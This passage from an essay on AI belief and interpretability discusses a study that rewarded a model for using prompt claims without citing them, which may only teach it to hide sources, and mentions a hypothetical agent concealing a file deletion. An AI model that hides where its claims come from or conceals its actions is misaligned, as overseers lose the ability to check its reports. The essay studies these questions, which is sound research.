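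They then rewarded the model for using the claims without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores on some tests, but it may only have taught the model not to mention where a claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that training against one of their measures makes the measure harder to trust. Similarly, if an experimenter rewarded a jay for searching in the right place, the search would be weaker evidence of memory.

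Their measure also fits some beliefs better than others. Someone who says "according to the encyclopedia, Canberra is the capital of Australia" may believe it completely. When an agent states a belief about its own actions, citing the source may even be a good sign. "The log shows that I deleted the file at 10:40" is more careful than "I deleted the file" and lets the user check it.

### What internal measurements can add

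Because the written reasoning was suspect, Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's internal activity with a Jacobian lens, which translates activity partway through the network into the words it makes more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. In the original model, these words were much more prominent when the prompt contained a false claim. In the model trained on documents, they were no more prominent for a false claim in the marked part of the prompt than for a true one, both before and after the additional training with rewards.

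This is better evidence than the model's silence, since the rewards depended on what it wrote and not on what the lens showed. But training also reduced these words when the false statement was in an unmarked part of the prompt, so the model may have become less inclined to check what its prompt contains, which isn't the same as believing it. Its behaviour also suggests this, because it gave up claims under pressure more readily than models that had learned a single claim through SDF.

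Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believes what the prompt says about its situation, because for those claims they measured only whether its behaviour changed. The claim that rates.csv was deleted is of this kind. An experimenter could look for internal activity that represents whether the backup came before or after the deletion, replace it with activity from a session in which the order was reversed, and leave the text unchanged. If the agent then looked for the file in the wrong place and also gave the user the wrong account of events, one state would be guiding both its words and its actions. That result would be much harder to explain as copying from the text.

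### When "no belief" is the wrong default

Researchers in the ape-language studies attributed too much to animals, but others have attributed too little. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* describes how behaviourists and naturalists long avoided using beliefs or intentions to explain animal behaviour because they wanted to be rigorous and feared anthropomorphism. Researchers have since found complex cognition in apes, crows, parrots, octopuses and honeybees.

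Some people would accept weak evidence of scheming because missing a real case could be disastrous. Summerfield and colleagues disagree, arguing that judging evidence by how much its conclusion matters leads to groupthink and confirmation bias. They are right that the stakes shouldn't affect how we judge evidence, but a user can still guard against behavior that is unlikely. For example, a 5% chance that an agent will conceal a deletion may be reason enough to keep a separate log.

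Assuming that an agent has no beliefs can also lead to bad predictions. Suppose the coding agent's record wrongly lists a folder as backed up. An agent that relies on its record may skip the backup and delete the folder. A user who thinks of the record as text that affects only what the agent says will expect a false sentence at most.
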